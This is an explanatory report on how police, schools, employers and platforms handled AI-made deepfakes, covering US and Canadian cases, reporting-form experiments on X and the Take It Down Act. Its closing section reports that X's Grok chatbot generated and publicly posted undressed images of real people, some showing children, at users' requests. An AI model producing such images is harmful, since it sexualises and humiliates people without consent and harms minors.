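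Police told parents that they had not sent a subpoena, a legal demand for records, to the company behind the app or to any social media company. Subpoenas might have turned up nothing, since a company may keep no videos and US police normally need a warrant for the contents of messages. But 404 Media's *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart* describes Snapchat messages in which the boy discussed having spent $250 on the app through Apple's App Store, which should have left an account and a payment record. The boy also said he was writing from a school-issued device, which the district could presumably have examined even though it had no power to search his phone. It is unclear whether detectives or administrators saw these messages at the time.

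On 16 January 2026 the district announced that the police investigation had ended. It described an app that made classmates' photos "appear to move and dance", and said "no evidence shared with law enforcement depicted anything inappropriate". That may have been literally true, because nobody had given the police a video, but the police had not asked the companies most likely to have one.

A week later, police announced that a juvenile had been charged with harassment. FOX 29's *Radnor parents demand policy change after inappropriate AI images of students surface* reports that the investigation concerned the possible use of AI to make non-consensual sexualised images of several minors. The county district attorney's office brought the charge, according to KYW Newsradio's *Radnor parents demand change to district policy following inappropriate AI-generated images*. The district said police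 had helped write the January message and that Flanagan had signed it too. Flanagan declined to explain the discrepancy.

Harassment was easier to charge without the videos because the offence does not depend on nudity. In Pennsylvania it does require an intent to harass, annoy or alarm someone, which a defence lawyer could have disputed if the boy had shown the videos only to friends. The 2025 deepfake law, at least in outline, did not depend on nudity either, but it also required a harmful or deceptive intent. Prosecutors have not explained why they chose the older offence. They may have thought it easier to prove or more suitable for a 14-year-old. The federal Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, would have required proof that someone had published an intimate image, and investigators said they had found no evidence of sharing.

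Parents complained to a school board committee on 10 February. One asked why an admission "did not prompt a broader investigation", CBS News reported in *A juvenile was charged in an AI-generated image case in Radnor Township*. Others said the district had treated the incident as an off-campus matter and left them to file their own Title IX complaints. At a meeting with the governor in March, one mother said neither the school nor the police had known how to respond. Another said families needed to know whom to call and whether to save a phone or delete everything, according to WHYY's *‘Real world consequences’*.

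In April the board banned the use of AI to make sexualised images of someone without consent and classed it as sexual harassment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Radnor school district has banned ‘nonconsensual use of generative AI’* (2026) notes that the board did not settle when the rule would apply off campus, so the rule might not have changed how the district handled the December videos. Some of the mothers have since held a community forum on deepfakes. In a statement reported by 6abc's *Mothers, victims raise awareness about AI deepfakes at community forum in KOP*, the district said it had strengthened its policies and provided more training and support. Juvenile cases are confidential in Pennsylvania, and no outcome of the harassment charge seems to have become public.

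### What a subpoena found in Council Rock

Nine months before the Radnor case, police in another Philadelphia suburb had begun an investigation with similar rumours. Parents in the Council Rock School District told The Philadelphia Inquirer that boys had alerted a middle school principal to fake nudes on 14 March 2025. The principal met the accused boy and his father, but the school did not contact the police for five days. Some parents believe the delay gave boys time to delete evidence.

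Police then subpoenaed Snapchat, and the data they obtained included images. According to parents, the data identified 11 victims and led police to a second boy. Police charged both boys with unlawful dissemination of sexually explicit material by a minor. The parents said a court found both delinquent, the juvenile equivalent of a conviction. A lawyer for some of the parents said the district later agreed to move the boys to another school.

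The two cases are easier to compare than most because they happened in the same state within a year, and neither police force could rely on the school having a copy of the images. Council Rock's school reportedly went to the police later than Radnor's, yet the investigation there recovered more evidence. Police can therefore sometimes pursue a case despite disappearing messages, but a quick referral does not guarantee that they will find enough evidence.

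The comparison has limits. The Council Rock boys evidently sent images through Snapchat. If the boy in Radnor only showed videos to friends on his phone, Snapchat would have had nothing to hand over, and police would have had to ask the app's developer, who may have been harder to reach. The accounts of both investigations also come mostly from parents, since police in both places declined to comment or did not respond.

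### Broad offences and narrow ones

In Halifax, Levittown and Radnor, prosecutors secured pleas or brought a charge under offences such as harassment and stalking that do not mention images. Such broad offences let police act before any law addresses a new technology, and sometimes before they have found a picture. But they depend on conduct surrounding the image, such as sending pictures to the victims, as the Halifax man did, or publishing addresses, as the Levittown man did. Someone who makes fakes of a colleague and keeps them, or shares them with people who don't know her, may do neither. Laws about deepfakes can leave a similar gap. The Provincial Court of Nova Scotia notes that Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 banned sharing AI-made intimate images but not creating them.

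Broad offences also give people less warning. A 14-year-old who looks up "harassment" learns little about whether he may make a video of a classmate. The warning was even worse in Radnor, where the district told families that police had seen no evidence of a related crime. Police announced one a week later. A specific offence makes the rule clearer, as long as officials tell people about it.

A harm-based law can still be both broad and clear. It can cover pictures made by any method while specifying what the picture must show and what the offender must have done with it. Canada's two image offences are both fairly specific, but neither is limited to a particular technology. One refers to a "recording" and the other to a "representation", and that choice of noun largely determined whether a fake body counted. Spain's term "realistic images" also covers fakes without naming AI.

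Police and prosecutors also have to believe that the offence applies. The state senator behind Pennsylvania's 2024 law told Public Source that lawmakers "were hearing from the DA that it wasn't illegal" to make such images, because the existing law predated AI. Yet prosecutors in Lancaster charged two boys under offences that predated the 2024 law. An explicit clause can help even where an older one would have sufficed, because a cautious prosecutor no longer has to argue that the older one covers AI images.

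### Skill and priorities

If forensic capacity mattered more than the wording of the law, better-equipped investigators should do better under the same statute. The Northwest Territories case fits, since a specialist unit there seized devices and brought charges within weeks, while police in Winnipeg charged nobody under the same Criminal Code. The contrast between Levittown and Radnor also fits. In Levittown, nearly two dozen warrants led to a conviction, even though the state's own prosecutor thought its laws inadequate. Police in Radnor had newer and clearer laws but issued no subpoenas to the companies involved, and the case ended with a harassment charge.

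In the Halifax case, the defendant admitted the facts and the court had the pictures, so more police capacity or better forensic work would not have changed the outcome of the intimate-image charge. The wording of the offence matters most when the victims are adults, because the wide definitions that protect children don't cover them. When the victims are under 18, as in Radnor and both Canadian school-age cases, police have usually had an offence they could charge, and more depends on whether they can prove who did what.

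Radnor's result might reflect limited skill, priorities or a misunderstanding of the law. A lack of equipment is unlikely to explain why police didn't try a subpoena, since sending one doesn't require a forensic laboratory. Detectives may have been unfamiliar with such apps, or unwilling to pursue a 14-year-old much further after he had admitted something. They may also have believed the bikini story and concluded that there was no sexual image to look for. In that case, doubt about whether there was an offence would have limited their search for evidence that could have settled the question. Neither the police nor the district attorney's office has explained the decision.

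## How employers treated faked recordings and images of staff

An employer can respond to a fake recording or image of an employee without deciding whether anyone has committed a crime. It has to protect the employee as it would from any other harassment, but if the fake appears to show misconduct, it may also have to investigate that employee, and these two responsibilities can conflict.

Most sexual fakes require an employer only to protect the person shown, because nobody breaks a workplace rule by having their face put on a naked body. A faked sexual video of a teacher with a pupil would also look like evidence of misconduct. Whoever saw it first would probably report the teacher, colleagues would have to report suspected child abuse without waiting for proof, and the school might suspend the teacher before anyone asked whether the video was real. Managers can confuse protecting staff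 with investigating in other ways too. In Issaquah, the school put a staff member who was a victim of one of the fakes in charge of its inquiry.

The best-documented case of a fake that led an employer to investigate the victim involves a recording from Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, Maryland. The recording was audio and not sexual, so laws on intimate images do not apply to it. The school district still had to make decisions that it would have faced with a faked sexual video, such as whether to remove the employee and what to tell the public before it had proof.

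### The recording at Pikesville High School

On 17 January 2024 someone emailed two teachers a clip in which the principal, Eric Eiswert, seemed to insult Black pupils and Jewish people in the community. It appeared on social media about half an hour later. Police interviewed Eiswert that day, according to the prosecutors' account in *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025). He said he had never made the remarks, believed someone had used AI, and suspected the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whose contract he had talked about not renewing. Police publicly agreed with him on all three points fourteen weeks later.

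The district removed Eiswert from the school immediately and put him on paid leave. In *January 17, 2024, Community Update* (2024), superintendent Myriam Rogers told staff and families that the district could not "confirm the veracity of this recording" and had begun an investigation. She also called the statements deeply disturbing and said the district would not tolerate disparaging remarks. She may not yet have heard Eiswert's denial.

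Eiswert's union representative told a local reporter straight away that the clip was probably AI-generated. When the reporter published this, many readers took it for an excuse, according to the BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community*. One copy of the clip approached two million views within hours. Eiswert received threats, and teachers feared that someone had hidden recording devices in the building.

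Two weeks later, two other administrators were running the school and the district was offering pupils counselling. In Baltimore County Public Schools' *January 30, 2024, Staff and Community Update* (2024), the summary of a press conference repeats that the statements on the recording did not reflect the district's values. It does not mention that Eiswert denied making them or that the recording might be fake.

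Police arrested Darien on 25 April. The police chief announced "conclusive evidence that the recording was not authentic" (Michigan Public, 2024). Rogers said in *April 24, 2024 Staff and Community Update* (2024) that the temporary leaders would stay for the rest of the school year and that the district would investigate other employees named in the charging documents. Eiswert did not return to Pikesville and in July became principal of a middle school in the same county.

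### Fourteen weeks without a correction

This delay came more from a lack of proof than from the lack of a category for deepfakes. Eiswert and his union had told people on the first day that the recording was an AI fake, and the district did not need a rule on deepfakes to check. Rogers said the district had turned to the police and outside experts because they had the skill to determine whether the recording was authentic.

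Proof took time. The prosecution's expert found traces of AI-generated content and concluded that someone had added background noise to make the clip more convincing. Police also had to link the clip to a person. They arrested Darien after tracing the email account, before they got into his phone, which took nine months. The district had some reason to keep quiet in the meantime, because Darien still worked for it and a public statement might have alerted him. Paid leave may also have helped keep Eiswert safe.

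Eiswert gave a less favourable account of the district in a lawsuit filed in January 2025. He alleged that his union had told the district that forensic experts considered the recording fraudulent and possibly "entirely fabricated using AI tools", according to K-12 Dive. He accused the district of failing to correct the record while his reputation suffered nationally. The district declined to comment. If the union did warn the district, the district could at least have said that he denied the remarks and that experts doubted the clip. Some people would still have believed the recording, and others might have accused the district of covering up for him.

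Staff at Sixth Ward Middle School in Louisiana put an accused boy and a girl who had complained about him on the same bus, partly because nobody had found a picture. In Pikesville, by contrast, the district removed a principal the same day over a recording it could not authenticate. Neither a change of bus nor paid leave requires proof, but a recording looks more like evidence than a girl's description of a picture does, which gives a good fake an advantage over an honest complaint.

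In April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to disturbing school operations, so he accepted that prosecutors could prove the charge but did not admit guilt. The judge sentenced him to four months in jail. The offence applies however someone causes the disturbance, so prosecutors did not need a law on AI. In November 2026 a federal judge sentenced Darien to 20 years in prison for a separate child sex crime. He had admitted sexually exploiting eight boys, according to WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026).

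Several months after the arrest, a woman who lived opposite the school still talked to the BBC about the clip as though it were real, until her husband reminded her that it was fake.

### Bree Smith and the anonymous scammers

Bree Smith was a meteorologist at NewsChannel 5, a Nashville television station, for nine years. Scammers put her face on partly nude bodies and tried to extort money with the fakes, according to CBS News' *Former TV meteorologist fights deepfakes after her image was doctored*. Smith told Tennessee legislators about a viewer who received fake videos in which Smith seemed to promise sexual acts, along with a request for money to book a hotel.

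Smith and the station disagree about how it responded. She testified that her employer had told her that nothing could be done and that the images were not illegal, according to The Tennessean's *Bree Smith, NewsChannel 5 failed to get semi-nude deepfakes removed* (2025). HRD's *Nashville meteorologist claims Scripps ran sham probe, brushed off deepfakes* reports that she later alleged in a lawsuit that when she asked managers in October 2024 to involve the legal department, one replied that "the laws have not caught up with the technology" and suggested that she try not to dwell on it. The station manager told The Tennessean that the station had done everything in its power. He said it had pressed the platforms to act, reported the fakes to the police and had its corporate security team investigate, but "Nothing worked."

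Both accounts could be true. A manager might have made the remark in October and the station might have gone to the police afterwards, or the station might have tried everything without telling Smith much. The dates of the station's reports to the police and platforms would help settle this, but they do not seem to be public.

If the manager did say that, it is the clearest example so far of someone using a gap in the law as a reason not to act. It would have been a poor reason even if the manager was right about Tennessee's deepfake law. Extortion and fraud were already crimes, and an employer can support its staff whether or not anyone has broken a law. A television station can also easily warn its viewers about a scam, though it is unclear whether this one did.

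The deepfakes are only part of Smith's lawsuit, which she filed in federal court on 29 December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Deepfakes Spawn New Breed of Workplace Harassment Lawsuits* (2026), she alleges years of sexist treatment by a colleague, a poor investigation and retaliation, and calls the response to the deepfakes "the last straw". NewsChannel 5 said in a statement that it had thoroughly investigated all her concerns and that the suit had no merit. There seems to be no public ruling. Smith now works for a rival station, which has promoted her to chief meteorologist, according to FTVLive's *Life After Scripps* (2026).

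### A video of a Washington state trooper

Strangers made the fakes in Smith's case, but Collin Overend Pearson, who had served in the Washington State Patrol for 19 years, alleges that Patrol personnel made and shared an AI-generated video of him kissing another trooper while a voice says, "this is SWAT training, no homo". Pearson, who is gay, sued in December 2025 over what he describes as repeated discrimination, according to Johnson's *An AI deepfake was final straw for a Washington State Trooper*. Both men are in uniform in the video, so it would probably fall outside most laws on intimate images. It could still be workplace harassment if colleagues used it to ridicule his sexual orientation.

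Reports differ on whom he accuses. Most refer to Patrol personnel, but Kelley and Asghar's *Deepfakes in the Workplace* says he blames a supervisor, which could make it easier to hold the employer liable. The Patrol declined to comment because of the lawsuit, and nobody has publicly identified who made the video, according to *インシデント 1345*, the Japanese version of an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms.

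In September 2024 the Patrol also began investigating Pearson himself, after an anonymous complaint that he had behaved threateningly while working off duty at a gay bar in Tacoma. He alleges that the complainant used a false name and email address. KIRO 7 reports that investigators questioned staff and customers and did not sustain any allegation of misconduct. The case involved no deepfake, but it shows how little an accuser may need to start an investigation. A fake recording attached to such a complaint would make it much harder to dismiss.

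### When the image comes from outside work

Harassment outside the office can violate Title VII, the 1964 federal law that the Supreme Court later applied to sexual harassment. The victim has to show that the conduct was based on sex, race or another protected trait and was severe or pervasive enough to create a hostile work environment. Schwanda Rountree, a lawyer who represents employees, told Bloomberg Government that a fake made at home can contribute to such an environment if colleagues circulate or discuss it at work and the victim's job suffers. Courts would also consider whether anyone used work equipment, whether a manager took part and how promptly the employer acted.

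An employer's liability for harassment by a co-worker usually depends mainly on whether it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it, even if it had no part in making the image. Title VII would have been a poor fit for the Pikesville case, though, because the fake made Eiswert look racist but did not obviously target him for his own race or sex. That may be why he sued for negligence and defamation instead.

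Harassment by outsiders is harder for an employer to deal with, because it can't dismiss an anonymous scammer as it could a trooper. Under long-standing federal regulations, employers may be responsible for harassment by non-employees, depending partly on how much control they have. But in *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held that an employer is liable for a customer's harassment only if it intended the harassment to happen. That ruling could seriously hinder Smith's claims about the scammers, though not those about her colleagues.

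A California case suggests that an employee can win damages over a sexual image that isn't of her. An appeals court upheld a $4 million award to a police captain after people at work circulated a sexually explicit image that resembled her. Kelley and Asghar call the image AI-generated. That is doubtful, because a case that has already been through a trial and an appeal probably began before such tools were common. How the image was made should make little difference to the law, because colleagues harmed the captain by passing it around as if it showed her.

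For a short time, federal guidance said explicitly that sharing real or computer-generated intimate images without consent could contribute to a hostile work environment if it affected the workplace. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, approved the guidance in April 2024. The passage was brief, in a document of nearly 200 pages, and it created no new duty. But a personnel manager who was unsure how to classify a deepfake could have looked it up.

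The EEOC rescinded the whole document by two votes to one on 22 January 2026. The main dispute was over its sections on gender identity, which a federal judge in Texas had already struck down in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Vote Revokes Guidance Shielding Transgender Employees* (2026). The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said the majority could have removed only the sections it disliked and was "throwing out the baby with the bathwater", Michigan Public (2026) reported. A dispute over gender identity had also led to the loss of the Biden administration's Title IX regulations, including their explanation that harassment could include fake images.

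The vote did not change federal, state or local harassment law (Boyle, 2026, *Federal*). Employers have the same duties as before, but less official help in recognising that those duties may cover deepfakes. Robert Szyba, a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, told Bloomberg Government that companies should update their anti-harassment policies because general ones can give staff too little guidance.

### Why employers' records are hard to see

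There is much less evidence on employers than on schools, and the known cases are unusual. A school district and a state police force are public bodies, and Smith's job involved appearing on television. Almost none of the cases involve ordinary offices, shops or factories. One employment lawyer told Bloomberg Government that deepfakes were not yet widespread at work, but there seems to be no reliable count.

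Schools may have more such cases among their own staff than the lawsuits suggest. According to K-12 Dive, a Center for Democracy and Technology survey found that, among teachers who had heard of sexual deepfakes at their school in 2023–24, 43 per cent said staff were among those shown. Some of these teachers may have been repeating rumours.

Settlements probably hide some cases. When Eiswert settled with the district in late 2025, the district said it was "unable to share" the terms, and the Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, had to file a public records request for them. The Banner could do so because the district is a public body, but reporters generally can't get a private company's settlement this way. Confidentiality rules also limit what employers disclose about discipline, and many employment contracts require private arbitration of disputes. Since 2022, a federal law has let employees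 take sexual harassment claims to court despite such a contract, but it might not help someone shown making racist remarks in a fake.

Adult victims may also have more reason to stay silent. Parents did much of the public complaining in Lancaster and Radnor, whereas an employee who speaks publicly may risk a job or a reference. Schools must report suspected child abuse to an outside agency, but employers generally don't have to report a fake of an adult. If a manager handles a complaint privately, the only record may be in a personnel file.

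## How platforms sorted reports and removed images

Staff classify complaints at a school or office, but on a large platform the person complaining usually has to do it by picking an option from a menu. That choice can determine which rule the platform applies, whose account it accepts, how soon it has to act and whether a person ever looks at the image.

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a report joins a queue. Software ranks posts for review, favouring those that could harm someone and seem likely to spread fast, and moderators may never reach the rest. If a moderator finds that a post breaks a rule, Meta removes it and can store a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the picture so that software can delete identical copies. A user who disagrees with the outcome can appeal, but the appeal also joins a queue.

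For a fake nude of an adult, the main options work roughly like this in the United States:

| Option chosen | What the platform has to decide | Whose report counts | Legal time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity or pornography | Whether the picture shows more than the platform allows | Anyone's | None |
| Non-consensual intimate image | Whether the person shown agreed to it | Often only hers | None before 19 May 2026 |
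| Copyright | Whether someone posted a photo without its owner's permission | The owner's or an agent's | Prompt removal, with no fixed number of hours |
| Take It Down Act request | Whether it is an intimate image that she did not agree to share | Hers, or that of someone she authorises | 48 hours, since 19 May 2026 |

A platform's duty to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline does not depend on which option the user picked.

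### Reddit's ban and Meta's "photoshop" rule

Reddit was among the first platforms to decide what kind of violation deepfakes were. In February 2018 it closed r/deepfakes, a forum where users shared pornography with celebrities' faces added, for breaking its existing rule against involuntary pornography. It also reworded the rule to cover fakes explicitly. Reddit did not need a new rule because the existing one was based on harm. Closing the whole forum also meant that Reddit did not have to judge each picture separately.

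Meta banned sexual fakes in a less obvious place, its rules on bullying and harassment, which prohibited "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". In July 2024 the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered how that rule had worked for two AI-generated nudes. The Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes what happened to each.

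The first picture, on Instagram, resembled a public figure from India. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically, and then did the same with the user's appeal. Meta removed the picture only after the user appealed to the Board and the Board took the case.

The second picture, on Facebook, resembled an American public figure. Meta's specialists had already judged an identical copy and stored its hash, so software removed the new one without anyone having to report it. Meta said it had relied on media reports when it stored that hash. The Indian woman's picture had no media coverage, and Meta did not store its hash until the Board asked why it hadn't. If a woman has no public profile, there would usually be no media reports for Meta to rely on.

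The Board asked Meta to replace "photoshop" in its rule with a broader term that would cover generative AI, change "derogatory" to "non-consensual", and move the rule to the policy on sexual exploitation. These were sensible requests, but the Indian picture had stayed up because nobody had reviewed it, not because of the old wording. Meta's instructions to moderators already covered putting a real person's head on a nude body, and the company accepted that the picture broke the rule as soon as its staff examined it.

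The reporting menu could still have caused trouble if a moderator had reviewed the report. The user chose "pornography", and Meta thought the picture complied with its separate nudity policy, which banned close-ups of bare buttocks but not a nude seen from behind at a distance. A moderator who checked only that policy might have left the picture up. Few users would think to report such a picture as bullying, especially when it appears on an account meant to entertain strangers.

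### A woman who had closed her account

A later case shows more clearly how the outcome can depend on which rule Meta applies. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged it the next day, and two users later reported it as pornography. One of them appealed. No moderator reviewed the video in response to any of this, according to the Oversight Board's June 2026 decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*.

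The user who appealed said the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists decided that the video broke no rule and limited it to adults. The nudity policy applies regardless of consent, but the woman was not undressed enough to violate it. The policy on non-consensual intimate images defines "near nude" more broadly, including lingerie in a private setting, but it requires some sign that the person shown did not consent. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was a real person, because she had not reported the video. The company would have removed it if she had.

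She had already closed her account, and the Board presumed this was because the same user kept making sexual content from her image. Meta's rule therefore required a report from someone who had apparently left the platform because of the abuse.

Meta was strict because it can't easily check whether a stranger speaks for the woman in a video, and people could use false reports to remove pictures that consenting adults had shared. The Board proposed letting users name trusted friends or relatives who can report on their behalf. It also asked for a separate menu option for AI-generated sexual impersonation, because experts had told it that general options such as "nudity" or "harassment" often led to inconsistent results.

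A separate reporting option might well have helped here, because Meta would have known that somebody thought the woman was real, which was not clear from the word "pornography". But it would not have helped if the report had again ranked too low for review. By then Meta had extended its rule on non-consensual images to AI-made ones, but it still had not replaced the word "photoshop", almost two years after the Board first asked.

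### Fifty pictures on X

The strongest evidence on how much the choice of reporting form can matter comes from *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, by a team based mainly at the University of Michigan. The team used AI to create nude pictures of five women who do not exist, then used facial-recognition software and reverse-image searches to check that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts with the same pornographic hashtags.

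The team waited at least ten days to see whether X would find the pictures by itself. The team then reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts through X's copyright form, and the 25 from the other five through its form for non-consensual nudity. The core of the message was almost the same on both forms. On the copyright form the woman wrote that she owned the copyright to the photo, and on the nudity form she wrote that it was a photo of her. On both she wrote that she did not consent and asked X to remove the picture immediately.

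X removed all 25 pictures that the team had reported as copyright violations and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. The removals took between about 13 hours and just under 25. During the three weeks of the study, X removed none of the 25 pictures reported as non-consensual nudity. It also did not reply to those reports or penalise the accounts that had posted the pictures.

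X's policy, last updated in December 2021, already expressly banned sexual deepfakes and called for the immediate, permanent suspension of anyone who first posted them. The experiment largely isolates the effect of the reporting route, including the law behind it, because the pictures, the accounts and most of the wording were the same across routes. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a platform that ignores a valid notice can lose its protection from lawsuits over its users' copyright violations. In 2024 no federal law required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images of adults, and another statute generally shielded them from liability for what users posted.

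But the forms differed in more than the law behind them. A copyright complaint includes a link to the original photo, which a moderator can compare with the reported image, while a complaint about consent is harder to check on a site that allows consensual pornography. The copyright messages were also longer, because in an early test X asked for more information before acting on a brief one. The nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented woman cannot have. X may have set the nudity reports aside for that reason, although it could have told the people who filed them.

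There are also fewer than 50 independent results. X seemed to handle reports in batches, removing all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so it may have made only about five decisions for each form. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because if X had removed five of ten such batches at random, the chance that all five would be copyright reports is 1 in 252.

How far the result applies elsewhere is less clear. The team tested one platform in 2024, with pictures of young white women, and the posts drew about eight views each. X might have responded differently to a post that thousands of people had seen. But low view counts can't explain the gap in removals between the two reporting forms, since the pictures X removed had slightly fewer views than the ones it left up.

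### Copyright as a workaround

A victim often can't honestly report a fake nude as a copyright violation, because copyright in a photo normally belongs to whoever took it. If a boy makes a fake from a team photo or a picture her friend took, she has no copyright to assert. She has a better argument if he started from her own selfie, since the fake is then arguably an unauthorised adaptation of her work.

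Even a woman with a good copyright claim takes a risk by filing it. X's copyright form required a street address, and X sent the full complaint, including the complainant's name and address, to the user who had posted the picture. The nudity form did not ask for a street address. If a woman's harasser does not know where she lives, the copyright form could be more dangerous for her than the nudity form, even though it was the one that worked.

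Copyright reports were also a slow way to remove copies of an image. In a preliminary test, Qiwei and colleagues reported one of two identical pictures, and X left the other up even when the same account had posted both.

X accepted all 25 copyright claims, although they were doubtful because US copyright law generally does not protect an image that AI generated without enough human authorship. X was apparently more willing to remove an image than to investigate who owned it. This helps victims, but it also helps anyone who wants someone else's post removed.

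### The Take It Down Act

The researchers argued that victims needed their own removal law, with the force of copyright law but without its conditions. Congress passed one, the Take It Down Act, which the president signed on 19 May 2025. The act immediately made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Platforms had a year to prepare, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to offer a way to request removal and take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

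The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists what makes a removal request valid. The person shown, or someone she authorises, must sign it, give enough information for the platform to find the picture, state in good faith that it is non-consensual, and supply contact details. She does not have to own the photo. The Act requires only "reasonable efforts" to find copies, so it is less certain how hard a platform has to look.

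Other countries have set similar limits. The UK has a 48-hour limit too, and India gives platforms 24 hours, according to the Oversight Board.

In September 2026, a federal court sent a 38-year-old Ohio man to prison for 15 years, the first sentence under the Act's criminal part. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that he had pleaded guilty to publishing "digital forgeries", the Act's term for deepfakes, and to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. He had threatened women with sexual assault and posted hundreds of images on a website devoted to child abuse. The length of his sentence is therefore a poor guide to what someone would get for sharing one fake nude of an adult.

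Local police had twice charged him with misdemeanours in early 2025, and he kept harassing women after his release. Ohio has no law specifically on deepfakes. The new federal offence filled part of that gap, although prosecutors could have charged the stalking without it.

Enforcement against platforms has so far consisted mostly of letters. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) announced in May 2026 that it had reminded 15 companies of the deadline, including Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and X, and had opened a website for complaints. It also wrote to 12 nudify sites that it did not name, alleging that they had no process for requesting removal, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The FTC warned the sites that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but said the letter was not a formal finding. It objected to the missing process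 rather than the software, which the Act does not ban.

The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a September notice, explains how victims can complain if a platform misses the 48-hour deadline. No FTC case against a platform seems to have become public since. No one seems to have repeated the X experiment under the new law either. Repeating it would be the simplest way to find out whether reports of non-consensual nudity now work as well as copyright claims did.

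### What the forms said in May 2026

The 48 hours begin only after a victim finds the form and fills it in correctly. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, checked 16 platforms three times in the week before the deadline. It found a way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store, though the wording varied a good deal.

| Platform | What users could find | Did the wording mention fakes? |
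|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | An option inside "Adult content", for account holders only | Yes, "Adult deepfake content" |
| Discord | An option for intimate images | Yes, images "digitally manipulated" to depict the user |
| Google Search | A removal request under nudity or sexual material | Yes, content that "falsely portrays me" |
| Reddit | The same option as for real intimate images | Yes, "fake or lookalike pornography" |
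| Tinder | An option under safety or privacy concerns | Yes, "including deepfakes" |
| TikTok | An online form, but no dedicated option in the app | Yes, on the form |
| YouTube | A privacy complaint and a Take It Down form, but no option in the app | Yes, in the privacy complaint |
| Tumblr | A Take It Down option in the app | No |
| Twitch | An option for non-consensual exploitative images | No, though the company has indicated that it covers them |
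| X | An option in the app named after the Act | Not in the option's name |
| Snapchat | Several options in the app about nudity and leaked nudes | No |

Snapchat's reporting menu matters most for the school cases because so many of those pictures were shared on the app. One option was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes". A girl who has never taken a nude photo could reasonably think this option didn't apply to her. X's option mainly helps people who have heard of the Take It Down Act.

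Meta had a specialised form that listed deepfakes separately, but when the Oversight Board examined it, only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. Meta said it was extending the form to the whole country. It told Indicator that it supported the Act and had already been complying with it for several months.

Even clear wording can't help a victim who cannot identify the image to report. The girls at Radnor and Sixth Ward had only heard about the images from classmates, so they could not have told a platform which post to remove.

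### Removing too much

Pfefferkorn worries that the Act will make platforms remove lawful material. A platform has 48 hours to decide, faces large fines if it wrongly leaves a picture up, and has legal immunity if it removes one by mistake in good faith. She told Indicator that the result was a rule of "shoot first, ask questions never". She fears that people will use the Act against sex workers, trans people and political opponents of the administration. President Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", which gave some support to critics' concerns.

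Platforms removed legitimate images before they had any such deadline. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) concerns an altered picture of political candidates that Meta took down, apparently under its "photoshop" rule, and restored once the Board took up the case. X also accepted 25 doubtful copyright claims, which is another reason to take the objection seriously.

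Supporters can reply that the Act covers only intimate images and requires a signed statement. In discussing Meta's own rules, the Oversight Board accepted that presuming AI-made sexual images to be non-consensual would occasionally remove one that somebody had agreed to, but it considered the harm to victims serious enough to justify this. It also rejected labelling the images instead, because a fake nude humiliates the woman in it even when everybody knows it is fake.

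This reply is convincing for a fake nude of a private person on Instagram, which bans most nudity. It is weaker for a performer who posts lawful pornography on a site that allows it, because she could lose income each time a hostile stranger pretends to be her representative. The DMCA lets a user contest a removal through a formal counter-notice, but the Take It Down Act requires no equivalent, so a performer would depend on the platform's own appeals. Meta's record on appeals is poor. In the 2024 cases, it automatically closed appeals from both the user who wanted a picture removed and the user who wanted one restored.

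Pfefferkorn also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, especially X. There is no public case against any platform, so it is too early to judge that prediction.

### Grok

Removal rules are designed for pictures that users upload and the platform only hosts. At the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to undress people in photos, and Grok posted the altered images publicly. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Just over half showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Some of the pictures users made with Grok showed children.

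Reporting images one at a time was a poor remedy because another user could request a new one in seconds. The US removal duty was still four months from taking effect, and it might not have covered many of these images. The Act's definition requires nudity or sexual conduct, so a fake of a woman in a bikini would probably fall outside it.

X's owner, Elon Musk, at first joined in. He asked Grok to put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect", according to Masnick (2026) in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. As criticism grew, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 14 January 2026 xAI, Grok's developer, restricted image editing for all users after regulators in several countries raised concerns, according to Muvija M (2026) in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*.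 Restricting the tool could stop images that no victim had yet discovered, which a reporting form can't do.

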